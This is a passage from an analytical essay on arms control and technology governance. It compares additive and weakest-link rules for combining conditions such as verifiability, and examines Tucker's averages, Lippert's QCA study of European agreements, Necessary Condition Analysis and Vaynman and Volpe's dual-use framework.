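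Even on the looser standard, the bans do not show that states can manage without any transparency. Both treaties require members to be open about eliminating their stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth define verification broadly enough to include this, along with satellites and ordinary intelligence work. They suggest that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision because states could see one another's large warships under construction. Like the 1963 test ban, these cases show that inspection is not a necessary condition, but some way of seeing violations may still be.

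Scharre and Lamberth call simplicity essential, along with clarity, but they count the two bans as notable exceptions to this rule. Each treaty opens with a flat promise never to use the weapon, but its definitions contain complicated exemptions. Simplicity therefore helps but isn't necessary, at least for weapons that already exist and whose details negotiators know.

Tacit restraint is harder to interpret. The American and Soviet governments held back on neutron bombs without a treaty, so restraint doesn't require a written agreement. It's less clear that a rule restrained them. Each government might have feared the other's response, or might have cared little for the weapon, and only the first case would involve something like a regime. Germany's withdrawal of its sawback bayonet in the First World War is easier to explain. The army acted alone, after reports that British and French troops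 were torturing and killing soldiers who carried one.

Restraint in bombing cities is the closest example of a regime that failed because of one weak condition. Only two countries had to comply, both entered the Second World War seeking restraint, and neither could have hidden a raid on a city. But as Lamberth and Scharre recount, air forces could not reliably control where their bombs fell. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and restraint ended.

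A defender of the additive rule could reply that the wish for restraint was already weakening as the war grew worse, so several scores were falling at once. The submarine case is similarly ambiguous. Surfacing to give warning exposed submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships, so crews could not safely obey. The rules also allowed some attacks and forbade others, which Scharre and Lamberth regard as a separate weakness. They think that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have worked.

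### When verifiability is necessary

Scharre and Lamberth make a more precise claim about verifiability in passing. Mutual restraint lasts, in their account, because states either hold norms against a weapon or fear how an adversary would respond. They say that states need some means of verification "when restraint depends upon reciprocity." Verifiability would then be necessary for restraint that rests on fear and unnecessary for restraint that rests on norms. In the notation used for Ostrom's theory, with the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, restraint would score

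max( norms, min( fear of reprisal, verifiability ) )

The mine ban could work without inspectors if its members had come to regard mines as illegitimate. Being able to detect a violation sometimes does not prevent it. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, gassed his own people without fear of retribution. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas.

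Lamberth and Scharre cite one large study of how often norms suffice on their own. James Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, though domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying. "Unilateral restraint is rare," he concluded. Norms alone therefore seem rarely enough to maintain limits on fighting between enemies, which makes verifiability close to necessary. The study is weaker evidence about peacetime limits on building or keeping a weapon.

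Monitoring also involves a trade-off, on which Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: the transparency that reassures one side may also expose the other's weaknesses to exploitation. A more intrusive inspection system can therefore make an agreement easier to verify but the parties less willing to sign it. An additive rule would count the full improvement in verifiability, but would count the loss of willingness only if someone rescored the other conditions.

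### Horribleness against military value

Comparing chemical and nuclear weapons tests whether one feature can compensate for another, because each has a feature that favors a ban and one that works against it. Chemical weapons have some military value, since the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks, which restrict their view, make breathing difficult and spoil their aim. Their horribleness made up for that value, and most states have given them up, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the suffering they cause and the fear of retaliation in kind.

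The greater horribleness of nuclear weapons did not make up for their greater military value. This could mean that one factor can offset another only up to a limit, or only that the military advantage was too large to outweigh.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear weapons score 10 for horribleness and 10 for military value, while chemical weapons score 7 and 4. Subtracting military value from horribleness gives 0 for nuclear weapons and 3 for chemical weapons, so an additive rule with a pass mark of 2 correctly separates them. So does a rule that makes a military value below 8 a necessary condition for a ban. Comparing these two weapons therefore can't show which rule is better. That would take a weapon on which the rules disagree, such as one with a horribleness of 10 and a military value of 8, which the additive rule passes and the necessary-condition rule rejects.

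Scharre and Lamberth lean toward the trade-off, calling it oversimplified to say that no weapon with military value can be banned. But they also describe military value as the most important influence on desirability and say that states want their own security above all else. Those two claims are compatible with either a heavy weight on military value or a threshold beyond which no other factor counts.

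Military value has also not blocked every kind of nuclear regime. It may prevent abolition, but it has not stopped states from limiting who else gets the weapon. Vermeer counts it among the clear successes that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that only ten states have acquired one although dozens could. President Kennedy had predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them by the 1970s.

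### Tucker's averages

Of the frameworks discussed here, only Jonathan Tucker's has an explicit rule for combining ratings. In *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), a volume for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Tucker graded each technology high, medium or low on the five traits and "then averaged" the grades. Moodie's Arms Control Association review of Tucker's 2012 book describes the same traits and grades but does not mention the averaging.

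The five traits are:

- **Embodiment.** Hardware is easier to govern than intangible information, which people can share without detection.
- **Maturity.** The grade is high during advanced development, medium during commercialization and low during early research, when nobody can yet assess the risk.
- **Convergence.** A technology that draws on many disciplines is harder to govern than one that comes from a single field.
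- **Rate of advance.** Rules have more trouble keeping pace with a fast-moving technology.
- **International diffusion.** Governance is easier when fewer countries have access.

Tucker rejects the idea that all five criteria are necessary. He thinks a technology is unlikely to meet every one and says that "meeting most of them is indicative of high governability."

To average grades, an analyst has to convert them to numbers. If high is 3, medium 2 and low 1, and the analyst rounds to the nearest grade, four highs and a low average 2.6, which is high, while three highs and two lows average 2.2, which is medium. A technique that consists purely of know-how, and so scores low on embodiment, could therefore earn the top grade if it scored high on everything else. Tucker takes that grade to mean that a technology is susceptible to the full range of measures, including binding law. No single trait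 is necessary for the top grade. This is consistent with the earlier table of hidden floors, given five equal conditions and a required average three-quarters of the way up the scale.

Averaging does limit the effect of a mistaken grade. Embodiment was hard to define, according to *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (Sprinkle 2013), a review of the later book. One contributor, Alexander Kelle, objected that DNA is both tangible and a carrier of information. If two raters disagree over whether a DNA-based technology should score high or low on embodiment, their averages will differ by 0.4, which moves the overall verdict by one grade at most. Under a weakest-link rule, the same disagreement could move the verdict from low to high.

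Tucker does use requirements elsewhere in the framework. Before grading governability, the analyst grades the risk of misuse by averaging four other traits, such as ease of misuse and magnitude of potential harm. But a technology can't score above low on risk unless it could do more harm than existing technologies. Magnetic stimulation of the brain scores low because an attacker could harm only one person at a time.

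His verbal definitions of the risk grades also fit poorly with averaging. Risk is high if misuse is imminent and could cause large-scale harm, medium if only one of these holds, and low if neither does. A technology that scores high on imminence and harm but low on the other two traits would be high-risk by the definition but medium-risk by the average.

The framework then treats a technology as ripe for regulation if its risk and its governability are both at least medium. High scores on some factors can therefore offset low scores on others within each rating, but a high rating on one cannot make up for a low rating on the other. Desirability and feasibility seem to work in much the same way in the arms control studies. The risk requirement, though, concerns whether regulation is worthwhile, not whether it would succeed. For technologies with low governability, Tucker would use training,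 professional codes of conduct and other informal measures.

The exercise does not test whether the average predicts governability. The 14 technologies were contemporary, and for most of them the governance measures under discussion had not yet been chosen. Checking the grades would require seeing years later which technologies proved governable, or grading older technologies with known outcomes on the same five traits.

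### Consensus in Vermeer's four cases

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI, and because the four differ from one another. He did not set out to build a score, but he draws three themes from the cases: sustained consensus on norms, the greater difficulty of controlling things that aren't physical, and cooperation between governments and private companies.

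Encryption is his main evidence for consensus. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It then opened public talks with academics, who came to accept a limited national security review of their work. This agreement faded as banks and online shops began to need strong encryption. Export controls lasted some years longer, until a critical 1996 report from the National Academies, new legislation and court cases led to the removal of nearly all of them.

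This history fits the claim that a regime needs consensus to last. But for a while the government kept the controls in place without agreement, through its legal power alone. A national government can compel its own companies more easily than a group of states can compel one another.

Genetic engineering is a clearer example of someone breaking an existing rule than of what happens when consensus disappears. In the 1970s, scientists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Researchers everywhere observed the pause. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited, in breach of Chinese regulations. Some colleagues knew what he was doing and did not stop him. Vermeer describes an open split among leading scientists over a new moratorium, but that split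 came after the births.

Vermeer matches combinations of traits to types of regime rather than scoring AI by a total or a minimum. He suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but accessible might be better suited to the approach used for genetic engineering. A missing trait therefore changes the recommendation instead of lowering a score. Four cases with four different profiles can't show whether the recommended regime would succeed.

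Other writers compare technologies without needing a score. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Many use the comparison to borrow concepts, to warn against failed approaches or to open ambitious proposals to discussion. None of these uses depends on the two technologies being closely alike.

Some of the works, however, do claim that certain conditions are necessary. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of weapons. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The treaty and the plan also differed in many other ways, including what they asked the Soviet Union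 to give up, so the contrast can suggest that these conditions were necessary but can't establish it.

### What counts as success

The studies also differ on the outcome the conditions are supposed to produce. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, even if only partly or temporarily. Vermeer defines a failure as a broadly adverse outcome that results from a breach of existing controls.

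If governability means how far rules can limit a technology, much of what went wrong with encryption is hard to classify, because the controls themselves caused the harm. American software firms lost sales abroad, and weak "export-grade" encryption left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the global spread of strong encryption, so a study that measured only restraint would record a partial success. He calls the Internet's early governance a possible best case because the government paid for research and then left the private sector free to experiment. Under the same definition, that success is not evidence that the Internet was governable.

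In *Concluding Observations*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of three technologies, followed by biological and then information technology. She explains the order by their origins and uses, the materials they need, the effort that misuse takes and the damage it can do. Nuclear technology is at least as favorable to governance as biological technology on each trait, and biological technology is at least as favorable as information technology. Any rule that gives credit for these four traits, whether it adds the scores, multiplies them or takes the lowest, would therefore never reverse her order, so cases like these can't be used to tell which rule is right.

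The chapter also compares 27 kinds of governance measure, such as export controls, codes of conduct and bans on hostile use. By a count of her entries, information technology has 5, nuclear technology has 21 and a partial twenty-second, and biological technology has 25. That tally would make biology the best-governed of the three, ahead of nuclear technology, which Harris considers the most amenable to governance. The tally gives a code of ethics the same weight as international oversight of what countries do with dangerous materials, which biology lacks.

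## Statistical and set-based tests for necessary conditions

Two methods quantify the search for counterexamples. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) treats "verifiable regimes" and "successful regimes" as sets to which a case can belong fully or partly, and identifies conditions, alone or in combination, that are associated with success. Necessary Condition Analysis, the method behind Dul's contrast between additive and necessity logic, plots a condition against an outcome and looks for a region with no cases.

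### Consistency and coverage

A researcher using QCA chooses a few conditions and scores every case from 0 to 1 on each condition and on the outcome. A score of 1 means the case is fully in the set and 0 means it is fully out. A case cannot score 0.5, because that would leave open whether it is more in the set than out. Converting raw facts into these scores, which researchers call calibration, often takes judgment.

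If a condition is necessary, no case should succeed to a greater degree than it has the condition. Consistency measures how nearly that holds, using the lower of each case's two scores:

consistency = sum of min(condition, outcome) ÷ sum of outcome

Researchers usually want a consistency of at least 0.9 before they call a condition necessary. Coverage divides the summed overlap between condition and outcome scores by the sum of the condition scores. It falls when many cases have the condition but don't succeed, which suggests that the condition may be trivial.

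Here are six invented regimes.

| Regime | Verifiability | Success | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Consistency is 2.9 ÷ 3.3, or 0.88, and coverage is 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or 0.74. Verifiability narrowly misses the consistency threshold because Regime D did fairly well with little of it. Regime E was easy to verify but failed, which lowers only coverage and doesn't count against necessity.

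If a second researcher gave regime D 0.4 for verifiability instead of 0.3, consistency would rise to 0.91 and verifiability would pass. With so few cases, a small disagreement about one score can change whether a condition counts as necessary.

With yes-or-no scores, the 0.9 bar also lets a condition pass as necessary when one success in ten lacks it. For example, the arms control treaties that the United States has joined normally have equal terms, but it also joined the SALT interim agreement of 1972, which gave it a lower limit on nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Under a strict reading of "necessary", that one case would rule the condition out, while a researcher using the 0.9 bar might keep it. An analyst who uses such a condition in a governability score should treat its absence as a very bad sign rather than as proof of failure.

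### Twenty-two European agreements

Few researchers have used QCA on arms control. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, applied it to 22 agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements of 2015 on eastern Ukraine. He left out export controls, humanitarian bans such as the land mine treaty, and agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

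He scored each agreement on four conditions:

- **Delegation.** How far the parties hand the running of the agreement to an outside state or international body.
- **National limits.** Whether the agreement caps a country's total weapons or troops.
- **Demilitarization.** Whether it restricts forces in a particular area, such as an island or a border strip.
- **Great-power rivalry.** Whether the parties include great powers that are rivals.

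Delegation comes in degrees, and the other three are yes or no.

Lippert scores an agreement's success mainly by how long it lasted. In the online appendix, an agreement that held for under ten years scores 0, and one that held for ten to twenty years scores 0.4. One that lasted longer but then broke down through suspensions or withdrawals scores 0.6. An agreement scores 1 if it is still in force, has evolved into a similar agreement, or lost its purpose because the rivalry ended. Lippert uses these as guidelines and adjusts for context. Thirteen agreements score 1, four score 0 and five fall in between.

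This outcome differs somewhat from governability. Russia violated parts of the 2008 peace plan for Georgia that concerned its forces in South Ossetia and Abkhazia, but the plan scores 1 because fighting did not resume. The settlements after the Second World War also score 1, although Lippert thinks they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. Lippert (2025) gives the same settlements only 0.5 in a chapter on delegation in his dissertation, *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*.

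No condition reaches the 0.9 threshold for consistency. The table shows each condition's consistency as necessary for success under three sets of scores. The first column is calculated from the scores printed in the article. The second comes from the online appendix, whose figures fit 19 of the agreements. The third comes from the dissertation, which scores success as yes or no for 19 agreements.

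| Condition | Article's scores, 22 agreements | Appendix, 19 agreements | Dissertation, 19 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| No delegation | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| National limits | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| No national limits | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Demilitarization | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| No demilitarization | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Great-power rivalry | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
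| No great-power rivalry | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The article's text gives a consistency of 0.53 for the absence of national limits, but its own scores give 0.68. The consistency of demilitarization changes most between versions, falling from 0.80 to 0.59 in the appendix, which drops three agreements and scores both the Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits and the Georgia plan as having no demilitarized area. A different condition has the highest figure in each column, so the ranking is unreliable, but no condition comes near 0.9 in any of the three.

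### The truth table

QCA's other step is to find combinations of conditions that are sufficient for success. The researcher lists every possible combination in a truth table and assigns each case to the row it fits best. Four conditions give 2⁴ = 16 rows, and Lippert's agreements fall into nine of them. Each row gets a consistency score for sufficiency, which is roughly how successful the cases in that row were.

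| Delegation | National limits | Demilitarization | Great-power rivalry | Agreements | Consistency with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Cyprus, Transdniestria, Belfast | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | No | No | Western European Union | 1.00 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Balkans | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Kosovo, Georgia, Minsk | 0.71 |
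| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Washington naval treaty, Germany 1990 | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settlements after each world war | 0.70 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | London and Anglo-German naval treaties, intermediate-range missiles (INF), conventional forces in Europe (CFE) | 0.25 |
| No | No | Yes | No | Tartu 1920, Moscow 1940 | 0.20 |

The researcher keeps the rows above a cut-off, often 0.75 or higher, and simplifies them. If two rows both lead to success and differ in only one condition, that condition makes no difference there and can be dropped. The Western European Union and Balkans rows differ only in national limits, so they merge into "delegation, no demilitarization, no great-power rivalry." The Western European Union row also differs from the Cyprus row only in demilitarization, so those merge into "delegation, no national limits, no great-power rivalry." The row with Spitsbergen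 and the other interwar agreements differs from every other successful row in more than one condition, so it stays as it is.

Lippert therefore finds three routes to success. Every agreement that followed one of them succeeded, but together they account for only 53% of the success in the data. The settlements after the Second World War, the 1990 settlement for Germany, and the Kosovo and Georgia agreements succeeded without following any of them.

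The truth table bears on the additive rule because it shows that the relationship between delegation and success depends on other conditions. Among agreements with a demilitarized area, no national limits and no great-power rivalry, consistency with success rises from 0.20 without delegation to 1.00 with it. Among agreements that differ only in having great-power rivalry, it falls from 1.00 without delegation to 0.71 with it. A simple sum would add the same amount for delegation in both groups. A single minimum for delegation would not fit either, because five agreements with great-power rivals succeeded fully with little or no delegation.

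Delegation may still be close to necessary for agreements that don't involve a great-power rivalry. Of the seven such agreements, all five full successes had substantial delegation, and the two without substantial delegation did poorly. Consistency is 0.81 for these seven, compared with 0.39 for the fifteen agreements between great-power rivals and 0.54 overall. But both of the agreements that did poorly were between Finland and Soviet Russia, so the contrast could reflect one difficult relationship.

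The routes also depend on judgments about particular cases. Lippert counts Spitsbergen as a great-power rivalry because rivals joined the treaty later, although he thinks the original signatories were not rivals, with the possible exception of Italy. He counts Åland because France saw Germany as a rival. If he had counted neither, both would have joined the Tartu and Moscow agreements in the same row, which would then contain two successes, one partial success and one failure. That row could no longer count as a route to failure, and the route without delegation would rest only on Lausanne and its replacement, Montreux, both of which concern the same straits.

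Lippert reads the row containing the missile and naval treaties as support for his hypothesis that national limits between great-power rivals lead to failure. Eight agreements in the table combine national limits with great-power rivalry, and two of them, the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 settlement for Germany, succeeded fully. The failures also lacked delegation and demilitarization, so the data support a narrower claim than the hypothesis.

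Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk share a row and have identical scores, but the first two were successes and Minsk was a failure. Lippert suggests that Russia could accept the outcome in Kosovo and Georgia but saw the loss of influence in Ukraine as a threat to its core security. If so, the decisive factor is something like how much a state wants what the agreement forbids, which isn't among the four conditions.

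Verifiability, actor numbers and consensus are also not among the conditions tested. Delegation comes closest to verifiability, but the two differ. The INF and CFE treaties score 0 for delegation, even though their parties inspected one another. The low consistency for delegation shows that agreements can last without an independent body to run them, but not that they can last when nobody can see violations.

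### Delegation as a sum

Before using delegation as a condition, Lippert measured it with an additive checklist. In a chapter of the dissertation that covers 19 agreements, he scores the body that runs each agreement on nine items:

- whether it can change its own mandate;
- how independent its management is;
- how independent its staff are;
- whether it can make its own assessments of compliance;
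- whether it can enforce the agreement;
- what resources it has;
- whether it monitors compliance;
- whether it carries out inspections;
- whether outside states take part.

Each item is worth up to one point, and he weights them equally for simplicity and because he is unsure what the right weights are.

The total score predicts success poorly, accounting for about 12 percent of the variation (r² = 0.12). Kosovo has the highest score, 7, and succeeded. Georgia and Minsk both score 6.5, but one succeeded and the other failed. Spitsbergen, Åland and Montreux each succeeded with a score of 1.

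That point was the involvement of outside states, and it works much better alone than in the sum. By a count of Lippert's scores, outside states took part in eight of the nine fully successful agreements and in only one of the other ten, Minsk. If only full successes count, its consistency as a necessary condition is 0.89, just under the threshold. In the sum it is only one of nine points, so an agreement can lack it and still score well.

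This doesn't establish that outside involvement is necessary. If partial successes count at half value, consistency drops to 0.67. Someone who searches nine items for the best predictor is also likely to find one that looks good by luck. And outsiders may have been willing to sign up to Spitsbergen and Åland because little was at stake. But the result does show that when a checklist adds up its items, eight that predict success poorly can obscure one that predicts it well.

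### The empty corner

Necessary Condition Analysis starts from a scatterplot with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If the condition is necessary for high outcomes, the upper left corner should be empty, because a case there would have had a high outcome without the condition. *Data analysis*, another chapter in Dul's guide, explains how to measure the empty space.

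The researcher draws a ceiling line along the top of the points, either as a series of steps, which suits scores with few levels, or as a straight line, which suits scores that vary smoothly. The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the area in which cases could fall, so it runs from 0 to 1. The p value is how often the same scores, shuffled at random, would produce an empty area at least as large. The chapter suggests looking for an effect size above 0.1, a p value below 0.05, and a theoretical reason to expect necessity.

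Suppose four invented regimes have these scores.

| Regime | Verifiability | Success |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.2 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| J | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| K | 1.0 | 0 |

With a stepped ceiling, the highest success at verifiability below 0.4 is 0.2, so the empty space there is 0.4 wide and 0.8 high, an area of 0.32. From 0.4 to 0.8 the ceiling is 0.6, which leaves a space 0.4 wide and 0.4 high, an area of 0.16. Above 0.8 there is no empty space, because regime J reached full success. The two areas add up to an effect size of 0.48.

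A regression line through the same four points rises by only about 0.08 as verifiability goes from 0 to 1, because regime K was perfectly verifiable but failed for another reason. A regression estimates how much the outcome changes on average, whereas a necessary condition only sets an upper limit on the outcome. Cases can lie anywhere below that limit, and the more often they fail for other reasons, the flatter the regression line becomes.

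Four cases are still too few. There are 24 ways to match their verifiability scores with their success scores, and eight of those give an effect size of at least 0.48, so the p value is 0.33. The smallest possible p value with four cases is 1 in 24, or 0.042, and with three cases it is 0.17.

When the evidence is good enough, the ceiling line can be turned into a bottleneck table, which lists the minimum score on each condition needed for each level of the outcome. The chapter uses a study of 108 salespeople in which ambition and sociability both appeared necessary for sales. Neither was needed for sales performance up to 40 percent of its range. At 70 percent, a salesperson needed at least 29.4 on ambition and 23.2 on sociability, and at the top of the range, at least 66.8 and 98.4. One person in the study had enough ambition for the next level of sales but not enough sociability, so more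 ambition alone would not have got them there.

The jet-engine powder was in the same position with diplomacy and sensors. The bottleneck table also shows that the floor depends on how much success the analyst wants. A regime that only has to slow a weapon's spread might need much less verifiability than one that has to stop it, so a single floor of 3 out of 10 would be too high for the first or too low for the second.

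### What each rule would leave in the data

Additive causes also produce an empty corner, so finding one does not show that the weakest-link rule is right. Suppose a regime's success is exactly the average of its scores on three conditions, including verifiability, each scored from 0 to 1. A regime with no verifiability can then reach at most two-thirds, so the upper left of the plot must be empty. The ceiling rises from two-thirds on the left to 1 on the right, and the triangle above it has an area of one-sixth, or about 0.17, which is well above the 0.1 guideline.

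If success is instead the lowest of the three scores, the ceiling is the diagonal and half the plot is empty. The consistency test from QCA also distinguishes the two. The next table gives the results for a very large number of regimes whose scores on the three conditions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How success arises | Effect size for each condition | Consistency as a necessary condition |
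|---|---|---|
| Average of three conditions | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Lowest of three conditions | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this ideal setting, then, the size of the empty corner, not its mere existence, helps decide between the two rules. The p value doesn't help, because it tests only whether the condition and the outcome are unrelated, and they are related under both rules.

Additive and necessary causes are harder to tell apart in real data. If the conditions tend to vary together, consistency rises even when success is an average, and it reaches 1 if a regime's three scores are always equal. Small samples also leave corners empty by chance, which makes additive causes look more like necessary ones.

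In *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, Feraco (2026) tested how much these estimates change for reasons unrelated to necessity. Feraco simulated thousands of datasets in which two variables were correlated but no necessary condition was built in. At a correlation of about 0.40, the average effect size was 0.201 in samples of 250 and 0.172 in samples of 10,000. Larger samples were more likely to include the rare cases that fall in the otherwise empty corner of the scatterplot.

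How the variables were measured mattered even more. Feraco kept the underlying relationship fixed and changed the questionnaire that measured it. Going from four answer options to seven raised the average effect size from 0.080 to 0.165, while the correlation barely changed. A researcher using the 0.1 guideline could therefore have reported a necessary condition with seven options but not with four. More reliable questions increased the average correlation from 0.255 to 0.366 but cut the effect size from 0.132 to 0.087.

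The criticism comes from a blog post about the method's use in psychology, where scales rarely have natural units. Feraco accepts that the method can make sense when the units mean something, as with the minimum salary banks require for a loan. Governability scores look more like psychology questionnaire scores. A verifiability score of 0.4 is an analyst's grade, and scoring the same technologies on a ten-point scale instead of Tucker's three grades would probably change the effect size. An analyst could reduce the problem by measuring verifiability in natural units, such as the share of staged violations that inspectors catch.

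### What the cases leave out

Small numbers limit both methods. Two of the four fully successful rows in Lippert's truth table each contain only one agreement. If either agreement collapsed, a route to success would shrink or disappear. Some of the 22 cases are also related, since negotiators based the London naval treaties on the Washington one and the Balkan agreement on the CFE treaty. The cases therefore provide less independent evidence than 22 unrelated cases would.

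Seven of the sixteen possible combinations have no cases. One of these combines national limits between rival great powers with strong delegation and no demilitarized area. Someone would propose that agreement after seeing the naval and missile treaties fail without an independent body to run them. The closest cases are the settlements after the two world wars, which the winners imposed on the losers. Researchers can assume an outcome for an empty combination, and QCA software offers solutions that do so to different degrees, but the results then depend partly on those assumptions.

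A condition that nearly every case shares will pass the consistency test whether or not it is necessary. All 22 of Lippert's agreements are legally binding because he chose only binding ones, so legal force has a consistency of 1.00. Yet the tacit restraint over neutron bombs suggests that states can hold back without a binding agreement. Coverage is meant to expose such conditions, but legal force has a coverage of 0.69, higher than the 0.65 for great-power rivalry, which varies across the agreements. When most cases are successes, coverage is high for almost any condition that the cases share.

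Both of Lippert's datasets also include only agreements that took effect. They leave out the 1999 revision of the CFE treaty, which never entered into force, and all the weapons that rivals never tried to limit together. Adding those would not change the consistency figures, because a technology with no verifiability and no regime scores 0 on both and adds nothing to any of the sums. Necessary Condition Analysis makes some use of such cases, because *Data analysis* counts a crowded lower left corner as support for necessity. But an analyst would have to score an untried regime as a failure without knowing that it would have failed.

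This gap matters most for verifiability. If governments refuse to sign agreements they can't check, nearly every regime on record will be verifiable, and verifiability will look necessary for success even if it is necessary only for getting governments to sign. We can't tell from the record, for example, whether the full test ban that negotiators gave up in 1963 would have held without inspections.

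## A comparison of twenty-four weapon technologies

The agreements Lippert studied all took effect, so they can't show how the weapons that rivals failed to limit were different. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead listed the technologies with which states have armed themselves since the industrial revolution, then looked at whether states had managed to limit each one and what obstacles they faced.

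Vaynman and Volpe build their explanation on dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military applications. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual use explains little by itself. Armored vehicles and nuclear technology are both dual use, yet they pose very different problems for an inspector. Vaynman and Volpe therefore separate two traits.

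*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no cargo ship carries, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, a state can cheat by passing off military work as civilian, and its rivals need better intelligence or closer inspections to catch it.

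*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has low integration, or is "niche," because it serves a few military missions and a few civilian purposes, usually on isolated sites. Aircraft and drones are highly integrated. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspection can reveal. If inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to verify a ban on armed drones, they might also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many the country could build in wartime, and how its commercial products work.

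Parties need more monitoring when a technology has low distinguishability, and they can safely allow less when it is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expected agreement to be easiest for technologies that are both distinguishable and niche. They expected a "dead zone" for technologies that are neither, and modest prospects for those that are only one of the two.

### How the study chose and coded its cases

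The list covers weapons, such as explosives, and the platforms that carry weapons, such as ships and rockets. According to their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe compiled it from five existing lists and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as a rocket's fuel pump; technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity; support functions, such as communications; and the means of production.

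That left 24 technologies. Five of them (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much that the study treats an earlier and a later period separately, which makes 29 episodes. Each episode gets a high or low grade on each trait.

To grade distinguishability, a coder considers the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how each side deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. To grade integration, the coder considers the range of uses and the cost. The code book has no formula for combining these factors and asks the coder to weigh their importance in each case, so a strong feature can outweigh a weak one. Air defense systems are expensive, which suggests low integration, but armed forces use them so widely that the study grades their integration high. Some transport helicopters can take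 on light weapons quickly, but the study still grades helicopters as distinguishable, largely because gunships look different from civilian models.

### Agreements in the four groups

The table sorts the 29 episodes by their two grades. The numbers of agreements come from counting the cases the study describes.

| Military use distinguishable? | Niche? | Episodes | Agreements | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
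| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology before 1970 |
| Yes | No | 16 | 13, plus 3 with controls only on defeated countries | Warships, aircraft, artillery, machine guns and others |
| No | Yes | 6 | 3 | Agreements: nuclear, chemical, early biological. None: early rockets, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles |
| No | No | 5 | 1 | Agreement: biotechnology from 1953. None: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, space technology from 1970 |

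Where a technology was distinguishable but widely used, states avoided or restricted inspections. Some agreements, such as the interwar naval treaties, relied entirely on each side's own intelligence. The Korean armistice allowed inspectors only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where they could go.

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider a flawed institution because of its serious verification problems. Some dual-use agents are microscopic, and military and civilian work can look the same from outside. An analyst who counts signed treaties would score the convention as a success without showing that its parties follow the rules.

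### Missiles, satellites and reactors

The numbers are small, so the study relies heavily on its histories of particular negotiations. Those of rockets and space technology are the most useful, because both technologies changed groups while the negotiators remained the United States and the Soviet Union.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Americans had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. But the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so finding a site did not reveal its purpose. Washington asked to inspect both missile bases and civilian launch centers, Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

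By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while long-range missiles had moved into hardened silos. American intelligence analysts could now tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the SALT negotiations.

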